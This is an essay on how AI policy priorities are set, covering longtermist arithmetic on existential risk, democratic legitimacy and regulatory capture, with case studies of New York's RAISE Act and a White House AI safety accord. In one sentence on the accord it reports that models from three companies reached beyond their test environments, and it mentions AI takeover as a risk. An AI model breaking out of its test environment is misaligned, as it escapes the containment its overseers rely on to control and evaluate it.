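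3. *Some present acts change their prospects.* The effects of most acts die away, but extinction would be permanent. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, also list preventing climate change, guiding the development of AI and investing money for later use.
4. *Such acts can outweigh nearer benefits.* If we multiply each outcome's value by its probability, a very small chance of securing so many lives is worth more than a large and certain benefit now.

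If a team lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, it saves, in expectation, 80 of the 8 billion people alive now. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, it also secures 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, of those lives. People alive now make up less than a millionth of the expected lives saved, so leaving them out would barely change the total.

The $2 million benefits audit prevented a loss of 100 healthy years. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, the future contains 10¹⁸ years of life, so a team with the same budget matches the audit if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 quadrillion. Another of his estimates, which includes minds that run on computers, is 10⁵² lives. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

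Counting future generations also changes how catastrophes rank. Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war falls from 5% to 0.1% if only existential catastrophes count, while his estimate for AI stays at 10%. Shulman and Thornley expect that a longtermist government with a fixed budget would therefore move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. For a longtermist, a permanent AI takeover could be almost as bad as extinction, even if everyone survived.

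### If nobody loses by never existing

Many people think we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create more happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but the absence of later generations makes it no worse. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. No estimate of the size of the future can answer this objection, because on this view the absence of those 10¹⁶ lives has no weight.

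According to Southan's (2022) *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Greaves and MacAskill reply that their case for longtermism doesn't depend on adding people, because we could instead improve the lives of the large population that will exist anyway. This reply preserves longtermism but changes its priorities. Someone who accepts it but still thinks nothing is lost if happy people never exist has a strong reason to stop a dictatorship from using AI to entrench itself permanently, but no reason to prevent extinction beyond the deaths of living people. She also needs to know what would make life better in ten thousand years, which is harder to work out than what would kill everyone.

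### Influence that fades

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks. One reason for pessimism is that experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and do worse over longer periods. Hardly anyone has correctly predicted what effects their own choices would have centuries later. And even if we make a just government more likely a hundred years from now, we may barely change the chance that one exists a million years from now.

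Tarsney's main model compares two ways of spending $1 million. One yields 10,000 healthy years for certain. The other slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which settlers spread through space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the long-term option is

*p* ∫ [*E* + *A* × *n*(*st*)] *e*⁻ʳᵗ d*t*

where *p* is the increase in the probability of survival, *E* the value of a year of life on Earth, *A* the value of a year of life at one settled star, and *n*(*st*) the number of stars that settlers have reached after travelling at speed *s* for *t* years. The last factor shrinks the benefit over time, because in each year there is a probability *r* that humanity dies out after all. The number of stars grows roughly with the cube of time, but exponential decay eventually overtakes any cube, so nearly everything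 depends on *r*. The long-term option wins only if *r* is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.34% a century.

Longtermists have two replies. The first, from Greaves and MacAskill, is to look for persistent states, conditions that tend to last once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, but survival is much less persistent, since people who get through this century may still die out in the next. The second reply is that nobody knows *r*. If there is a modest chance that it is very low, the futures in which it is low contain so many lives that they dominate the average. Tarsney accepts that the case for longtermism looks robust to someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, that case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

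### A wizard and a wallet

Cremer and Kemp use a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging to explain the trouble with minuscule probabilities. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but there is a tiny chance it's true, and if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet maximizes expected value. Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it lets a large enough payoff outweigh any improbability.

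Longtermists usually answer that an AI catastrophe is nothing like the wizard, since people buy insurance against a 10% risk and even a 1% risk. Cremer and Kemp object that this sidesteps the problem, because it gives no guidance on speculative risks with much lower probabilities. They grant that there are good reasons to defend fanaticism, so a longtermist could also accept it.

That an institute's team of ten engineers has only a tiny chance of making the difference isn't by itself a good objection to their work. If a programme of a thousand people would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, its average member lowers it by 1 in a million, and it would be strange to approve the programme but refuse every post in it. The tiny chance becomes a good objection if the institute's director has no evidence that the whole programme works.

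### How many lives does a safer century secure?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument but disputes his arithmetic. Bostrom has to assume that a 1 in 100 million reduction in risk carries humanity through the whole billion years for it to save 100 million lives. But humanity faces new risk every century. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, it would have to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million, while many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

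People today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and the next few. Thorstad's model assumes that every century has the same population, *N*, and the same risk, *r*. People who survive this century can then expect humanity to last about 1/*r* centuries, counting this one, so lowering this century's risk by *f* adds *N* × *f* / *r* lives in expectation. The table applies this reasoning to Bostrom's billion people and a fall of 1 in 100 million in this century's risk.

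| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 50 |

The bottom figure is lower than the 80 lives that the same project saves among the 8 billion people alive now. Thorstad points out that making this century safer saves fewer lives if later centuries are more dangerous, so advocates weaken their case when they stress how dangerous the coming centuries will be, as they often do.

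Thorstad also reworks a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a hypothetical $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. In one of their models, it would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes that other risks are about 20% a century and that the programme's benefit is confined to this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. A government that values a healthy year of life at $100,000 might still fund the programme, but the case for it would hardly be overwhelming.

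The future population may also be much smaller than Bostrom estimates. Fertility has fallen to about 2.3 children per woman worldwide and is still falling. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which it settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Longtermists can answer that high-fertility groups may reverse the decline, or that most future minds will be digital. Thorstad doubts the first reply but takes the second seriously. The second has an unwelcome consequence, because someone who wants vast digital populations might protect them even at the expense of human beings.

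The main longtermist reply is the *Time of Perils* hypothesis, which Ord supports. It holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, as in the second row of the table. Someone who gives this even a 1% chance should expect a gain of about 100,000 lives from that row alone, far more than from the three rows below it. Thorstad's corrections therefore do not defeat longtermism for everyone, but they make its enormous figures depend on a forecast of lasting safety, which is a kind of forecast nobody has a track record of making.

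### May a government use this standard?

Shulman and Thornley, whose cost-benefit case leaves out future generations, object that the longtermist argument goes too far. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive now for a tiny reduction in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop developing technologies with even very small risks, or build underground colonies whose residents stay cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending that does little for survival, such as Social Security, parks and many kinds of medical care. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it.

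They think longtermists would lose little by giving it up, because the best ways of reducing existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and the returns on further spending diminish steeply. For example, if there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would reduce that risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same laboratories would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

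Shulman and Thornley's policy is sensible budgeting, but it may not satisfy a strong longtermist. They say it would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy would, but on Bostrom's arithmetic, falling short by one millionth of a percentage point is equivalent to losing 100 million lives.

Shulman and Thornley's compromise still gives future people limited weight. Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation, do little for the present generation. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, the amount that people would give up to honour their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government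 could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists may try to raise that figure by persuasion, but they should commit to not pushing the government beyond it. This commitment makes them safer allies for everyone else. It also means that future people count only as far as living people care about them, and someone who believes they count equally will find it hard to accept this as more than a political compromise.

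Ord rejected the charge of overshooting in an online exchange about the paper. Ord argued that we can count people equally no matter when they live, without demanding vast sacrifices for them, just as we can count people equally no matter where they were born. A longtermist may accept limits on what a state can force some people to endure for the benefit of others. Some people also object to extinction for reasons unrelated to the number of future lives, for instance because they feel they must not break a chain of 10,000 generations. Ord's own proposal was a modest increase in the world's spending on existential risks, from less than a thousandth of 1% of its output to at least a hundred times as much, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

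In reply, Shulman and Thornley's side limited its objection to the argument from the sheer number of future lives. Other longtermist arguments may not justify too much spending, but they don't establish how much a measure must reduce risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. Ord also doubted that a policy becomes undemocratic just by failing a cost-benefit test, since governments often run small, wasteful safety programmes. Shulman and Thornley's side accepted this and reserved "unacceptable" for policies whose cost exceeds citizens' willingness to pay by both a large factor and a large sum.

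Ord seems right that longtermists needn't endorse the underground colonies. MacAskill and colleagues' own argument for a duty to act relies on the personal sacrifice being comparatively small. But that limit doesn't come from adding up future lives, and a government that adopts it no longer sets its budget by that sum. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, acknowledge that standard arguments support only a minimal longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is true. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, ask that we give "significant weight" to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. A public body could accept that, but it would still have to decide how much weight is significant.

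### Values that few people hold

Cremer and Kemp's larger complaint is that the study of existential risk is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" whose values they doubt are widely shared. This approach combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being, and transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond human biology. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, and they doubt that many people would agree. They also argue that such values slip into policy advice. For example, Ord's book *The Precipice* recommended research on making advanced AI safe, when it could have recommended stopping or delaying AI or putting it under democratic control.

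Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is thin. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men, but neither figure measures what the wider public thinks. Shulman and Thornley cite a study in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Many people may have longtermist leanings they seldom think about, or the respondents may simply have been answering the question as framed. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they argue that it's risky for a field that speaks for all of humanity to rely on one.

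Some longtermists reply that people who care unusually strongly about the far future may specialise in a small field that most others neglect, while people with other values dominate the rest of public life. Each group then gets more of what it values most than it would if every field reflected the population's mix of values. This is a good defence of a private research grant, but it is weaker when the field's proposals would bind everyone, as Bostrom's proposal of ubiquitous surveillance against catastrophic technologies would. Defenders of specialisation expect other groups to join the debate before any government adopts such a policy. Taxpayers with all sorts of values pay a public institute's forty engineers, so its director, unlike a private donor, can appeal to specialisation only if somebody with the authority to do so gave the institute that speciality.

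### Capture and dilution

Longtermists judge capture by its harm to the long-run future, and the obvious example is an AI company persuading an institute to drop tests of dangerous capabilities. They also fear that an institute will gradually drift from its purpose. Bostrom warns that altruism is too scarce to use on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". An institute founded to keep advanced AI under control might start working on faked videos before an election, then on hiring software, then on chatbots for children. Each project would be popular, but after a few years only five of its forty engineers could still be doing the original work.

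Such dilution may be a serious mistake by longtermist standards, but it usually isn't capture. Voters who worry about faked videos are not a special interest in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A longtermist could answer that everyone alive today is a small faction of all the people who will ever live, and that this faction votes itself benefits at the expense of people who can't vote. But then nearly every budget a democracy has passed would count as captured, and the charge would no longer identify misconduct. Dilution becomes capture if a company promotes popular projects to draw engineers away from testing its models.

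A critic who says priorities are set wrongly also has to estimate the risk of extinction in later centuries. If the risk stays at 1% a century, counting future generations makes work to prevent extinction roughly a dozen times as valuable as it is when only living people count, and a good audit of hiring software could still be worth more than a poor safety project. If the risk falls to one in a million a century, that work becomes more than 100,000 times as valuable, and hardly any popular near-term project could match it.

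## Can a fair democratic process make a priority right?

The expected-harm and longtermist standards both judge a priority by its results. In principle, one well-informed person could apply either without consulting anyone else. People who use the procedural standard look instead at who set the priority and how.

Suppose a parliament orders an institute to keep thirty of its forty engineers working on hiring software. The director has good evidence that more of them should be testing whether models help people make weapons. She can accept that parliament had the right to give the order and still think the order mistaken. Philosophers call that right *legitimacy*. Whether the engineers are assigned to the right work is a question of *correctness*. Some writers use "legitimacy" differently. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses it to mean a widespread belief, among people subject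 to a power, that someone exercises it rightfully. Polls can measure that belief, but the people who hold it can be wrong.

### What does a vote settle?

Suppose also that parliament debated the order openly and voted freely. Three years later, a criminal uses a model to make a pathogen. A few more testers would probably have prevented this, and nearly everyone now calls the order a mistake.

*Pure proceduralists* hold that the only correct allocation is the one a fair process produces. If friends gamble at fair odds, the fair distribution of their money is whatever they end up with. On this view, parliament may come to regret how it ranked its priorities, but the ranking was right until parliament changed it. The philosopher David Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair. If fairness were all that mattered, parliament could choose between audits and weapons tests by tossing a coin,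 without any debate. Anyone who finds that absurd already believes that some reasons for a priority are better than others.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund himself argues that a process gets its authority partly from a tendency to find good answers, even if it sometimes fails. A jury's mistaken verdict still binds the jailer because jury trials do much better than chance, but a coin toss would not bind him. Estlund doesn't conclude that the wisest should rule, because other people can reasonably refuse to treat someone's expertise as a right to command them. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On this view, parliament's order was wrong, but the director still had a duty to carry it out.

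In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases the authority of the vote on equality. Citizens disagree about what justice requires and tend to judge in their own favour. An equal vote treats them as equals in a way they can all see. A director who quietly ignores the order puts her judgment above everyone else's, which wrongs them even if she is right about the pathogen. A majority loses this authority when it denies some citizens' equal standing, for example by taking away their vote or their basic liberties.

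Estlund and Christiano would both tell the director to obey parliament but would let her argue in public that it is wrong. They would disagree if the process worked badly. If legislatures did no better than chance on rare technological disasters, Estlund's reason for obeying would weaken but Christiano's would not. If rich donors had far more influence than other voters, Christiano's reason would weaken even if the donors had excellent judgment.

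Legislatures may not handle such disasters well. Estlund expects a decent democracy to do better than chance at avoiding great evils such as war, famine and epidemics. Voters can punish a government for a famine, and its successors learn from that. No government has a comparable record with AI catastrophes, and the worst of them might leave nobody alive to vote. Legislatures get much more practice with harms that recur, such as wrongly stopped benefits.

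A fair vote can make it right to follow a priority. Only pure proceduralists think the vote also makes the priority correct, and they struggle to explain why anyone should debate before voting.

### Four conditions from health care

To apply the procedural standard, a critic needs a test of whether a process is fair. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed one in the 1990s for health insurers and public health services that could not pay for every treatment. They doubted that fair-minded people would ever agree on principles detailed enough to rank a cancer drug against hip replacements, but thought they might agree on how to decide. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions:

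1. *Publicity.* The body publishes its decisions and its reasons for them.
2. *Relevant reasons.* Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
3. *Appeal and revision.* People can challenge a decision, and the body can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. *Enforcement.* Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the body meets the other three conditions.

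None of the four conditions requires a vote. A hospital board could meet them all, and a parliament could break several. A critic therefore has to check separately whether the body had the authority to decide.

### A New York law and a White House accord

Two American measures prioritize much the same AI problem. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The Act covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies agreed to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical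 risks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The expected-harm standard assesses each measure by how far it lowers the risk. The two measures differ under the procedural standard because one is a state law and the other is an agreement by companies.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Industry groups had lobbied against it, and by November they were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can sign it in return for "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature enacts afterwards. Hochul first proposed what City & State New York (2025) called a complete rewrite, taken almost word for word from a California law. She signed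 the Act on 19 December, after reaching a compromise with its sponsors.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amended law no longer forbids developers to release a model they judge to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The sponsors kept a requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. The state Senate approved the amendments 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The Assembly followed in March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

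President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. No legislature voted on the Accord, and it creates no new regulatory requirements.

Both measures have a mixed record on publicity. The public learned of Hochul's rewrite from people who had seen the document and described it to reporters, as in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reported that the sponsors' press release on the day of the signing did not mention the deal. But the legislature introduced the amendments in January and voted on them openly, so New Yorkers had more than two months to object before the amendments became law. Trump posted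 the Accord online the day he signed it, but he and the executives had met at a closed-door lunch, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Three weeks earlier, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations had asked Trump to publish a different document, a confidential framework for federal review of the most advanced models. They ranged from the progressive group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, and would probably rank AI problems very differently. But they agreed that a framework shared only with the largest companies might "enable regulatory capture". Their letter supports Daniels and Sabin's hope that people who disagree about priorities can still agree on how to set them.

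Hochul gave a relevant reason for her changes in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objecting that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That objection supports more precise wording, but it hardly supports cutting the fines by nine-tenths. Consistency with California, which caps fines at $1 million, is a better reason for the cut. Tech:NYC, an industry group, used this argument in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), where it welcomed clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states.

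Trump's reason for the Accord was that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord's language on hacking followed incidents in which models from three signatories reached beyond their test environments. In October a White House task force commissioned a report on three areas of AI risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to answer its questions. The task force set a priority by choosing those areas, and someone who worries more about jobs or children could fairly ask why.

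New York does better on appeal and revision. A new state office can write further reporting rules, and from January 2028 it must report to the governor and legislature with any recommended changes to the law. But people hurt by a model cannot sue under the Act, and companies may submit their assessments of some risks confidentially. Under the Accord, the companies themselves will meet regularly to set standards, and a citizen who disagrees with their choices can write to them or wait for an election.

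The enforcement condition applies to whoever sets the priority, not to the companies that must follow it. New York's voters can remove the governor and legislators, but that power didn't make those officials negotiate in public. The state can at least fine companies that break the law, though a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and in December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the audits have no completion deadline.

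Daniels and Sabin allow voluntary regulation, so the Accord does not fail automatically. But the companies hire the auditors, and the findings go to the companies' own boards. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability requires a competent body that can learn what someone has done, demand a justification and impose consequences. A board could do all this, but it answers to shareholders. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Such a panel can make the decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify the company's power to make them.

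The RAISE Act has the stronger claim to authority, because elected legislators voted for both the original bill and its amendments. But the Accord includes independent audits, which New York's legislators had earlier dropped from their bill. If audits prevent more harm than published safety plans do, the Accord could achieve more despite its weaker claim to authority.

### Statutes as a benchmark

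Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture don't specify how to measure the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. By this measure, capture occurs when special interests shape policy to suit an industry rather than the intent of the statute, and it can be weak, intermediate or strong. Carpenter gives the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices as an example of weak capture. In Carpenter's view, a rule whose costs exceed its benefits isn't necessarily captured, so this measure differs from the expected-harm standard.

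New York's new office would suit this test. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the legislature declares its intent to create more transparency, and adds that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. If the office let companies black out most of their reports without justification, a critic could compare that with the declared intent. She couldn't judge Hochul's rewrite the same way, because the amendments repealed and replaced the original article, and any lobbying that weakened the statute would have weakened the declared intent too.

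The Accord is even harder to assess because it doesn't implement a statute that it could depart from. If an industry persuades legislators to pass nothing, there is no statutory intent to compare the outcome with, so Carpenter's measure would miss some of the most successful lobbying.

International AI policy is often made without a legislature. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an inventory of AI governance initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, 166 of them by international organisations and 154 by national authorities. They ask separately whether the procedures are democratic and whether the outcomes are just. Two of the team, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that people too often judge global AI governance by its outcomes alone. They think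 political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much existing global AI governance falls short of it. If they are right, an international body could choose excellent priorities and still lack the authority to impose them.

### What does the public want?

Surveys show that many people want governments or companies to do more about AI. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, reported by The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. Answers like these don't establish priorities, because a respondent can want more done about every problem at once.

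Rankings are more informative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a separate test with 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues were advising campaigners, however, and the message that moves people most may not be about the problem they would fund first. They also point out that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that get little public attention. Majority opinion about AI may therefore have little effect on priorities.

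*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from nearer harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, and the likelihood and impact of those harms.

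The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The ratings did not fall in the larger third experiment.

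This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias. It is much weaker evidence about budgets or legislative time, because a respondent can raise her rating of one risk without lowering the others, while engineers and committee hours are limited. To find out whether extinction warnings divert resources, researchers would have to track staff, money or legislative time for several years and estimate how institutions would have divided them without the warnings.

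The third experiment also gives a reason not to copy priorities directly from opinion surveys. Participants rated the impact of existential catastrophe, if it happened, about as high as that of immediate harms. A ten-point scale is probably too short to show the difference, since few people can think that biased software would be as bad as the end of humanity.

Citizens' assemblies try to get more considered answers by having members, chosen by lottery, hear evidence and discuss it before they make recommendations. The British campaign group Connected by Data ran a small version, the People's Panel on AI, in November 2023. Eleven members of the public followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit and then recommended, among other things, a global AI body that includes citizens. Eleven people can't represent a country, and that recommendation concerns who should decide rather than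 which AI problems should come first. An assembly could produce a ranking if its members had to divide forty engineers between projects.

### Experts, outsiders and paid persuasion

In *The Ethics of Regulatory Capture*, Merlo criticises accounts of capture that define the public interest through democratic theory for neglecting "the fact of expertise", the good reasons for giving expert officials considerable power to decide. Few voters could judge whether a test would reveal a model's ability to help design a pathogen, and a parliament would be bad at assigning each engineer itself. A defender of the procedural standard can answer that parliament may delegate such decisions, and that the experts act on its authority as long as it can take the power back.

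Delegation also hands over some choices about values. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) examines the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. To rate a system's risk to fundamental rights, someone has to choose a conception of fairness or dignity, decide how to add up different harms and set an acceptable level of risk. The proposal spread these choices among many actors, including companies that would assess their own products, and Orwat and colleagues feared that the choices would lack democratic legitimacy.

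New York's law makes a value judgment in its definition of catastrophe. The original bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and amendments lowered the casualty threshold to 50. If the two thresholds represent equal harms, legislators doubled the implied value of avoiding each casualty, from $10 million to $20 million. They may only have been copying California. Engineers have no special authority to say which figure is right, so legislators should decide openly how to weigh casualties against money and leave experts to estimate the probabilities.

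National elections also exclude many people whom AI priorities affect, such as foreigners who use American models and everyone not yet born. Under Christiano's argument, these people have little reason to accept the result, because they never had an equal vote. Estlund's argument could apply to them if the process were good at finding answers that serve them too, but voters have weak incentives to look for such answers. The representation standard addresses whether such people should have a voice.

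Even the people who can vote may hold views that someone has paid to shape. The American Prospect reported that American Innovators, a group aligned with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sent New Yorkers mass text messages urging them to oppose the RAISE Act. Campaigners for stricter rules also plan how to persuade the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that warnings of extinction mobilise few people, so they recommend talking about everyday concerns such as jobs and children to build public demand for measures against AI risks generally.

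Persuasion is part of democratic politics, and a paid message can be true. But a preference carries less authority if people would abandon it after learning who paid for the message that persuaded them and hearing the other side's reply. A preference also authorises less than campaigners may want. If voters ask for protection for their children and get rules about pathogens, the rules may be wise, but their sponsors can't claim that voters chose that priority.

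### Capture of the process

Under the procedural standard, a special interest captures an authorised body when it deliberately corrupts or bypasses the process by which the body sets its priorities. The benchmark is the decision the body would have reached through a fair process. Bribery and concealed evidence are clear cases, and secret access can be another. A company that wins an open argument has not captured the body, even if the company profits and the decision turns out badly.

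The rewrite of the RAISE Act is a borderline case of a fair process. In the weeks before Governor Hochul signed it, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an attack ad against Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reports the "gut reaction" of one person who had seen Hochul's changes that the committee had scared her. That is a guess, and her office denied that donations affect government decisions. Bores had also held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, so money came from both sides. Industry groups had asked her to reject the bill and got a weaker law instead. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) shows the sponsors celebrating a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms",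 while The American Prospect described the changes as a major victory for AI interests.

The Senate's 58–1 vote is only modest evidence against capture, because the legislators were honouring a bargain their colleagues had struck under a reported veto threat. The best-supported complaint is that lobbyists exploited a private stage of the process. To prove capture, a critic would also need evidence that Hochul would have accepted a stronger law without that pressure.

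The Accord raises a similar suspicion. Brockman signed it for OpenAI, and in 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. But Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so a critic would have to show that the Accord would have been stricter without the donations.

Records could show whether a company had captured the invented institute. If parliament has told the institute to concentrate on software used for hiring, and a company privately persuades the director to move ten engineers to weapons tests instead, the company has captured the institute, even if the move saves lives. It would not be capture if parliament heard the company in public, questioned its critics and then voted for the move, even if the engineers did less good in their new jobs.

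## Who must be represented when AI priorities are set?

A parliament can set its AI institute's priorities by open debate and a fair vote without hearing from a worker in Nairobi who labels violent text for a foreign developer. She cannot vote in that country, though its choices may change what developers ask of her. Under the representation standard, her absence counts against the priorities themselves. The strength of her claim depends on who counts as affected and whether being affected is enough to entitle someone to a say.

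### Everyone who might be affected

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he worried about its implications. He recalled a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

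*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007) argues that a group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may vote on that. Most countries use nationality to decide who may vote, which makes some sense because people who share a territory tend to affect one another. But many effects cross borders. A government's fishing quota, for example, binds only its own fishermen but also changes the catch of foreign fishermen.

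Goodin argues that the obvious remedy, giving a say to everyone whom the decision actually affects, is incoherent because who is affected depends on what is decided. The hypothetical institute affects job applicants if it assigns its engineers to hiring software, but possible victims of an attack if it tests whether models help people make weapons. Nobody can therefore list the voters until the decision is made, even though those voters are supposed to make it.

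Goodin avoids the circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. That still leaves open who decides which options to consider, so *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) extends the principle to any decision that could arise from "any possible agenda". Nearly everyone in the world would then have a vote on nearly everything. Goodin thinks including people with nothing at stake would do no harm, since they would vote at random and leave the result unchanged. This seems optimistic, because such people may still vote out of loyalty or prejudice, and Goodin concedes in a note that non-random votes would be a problem.

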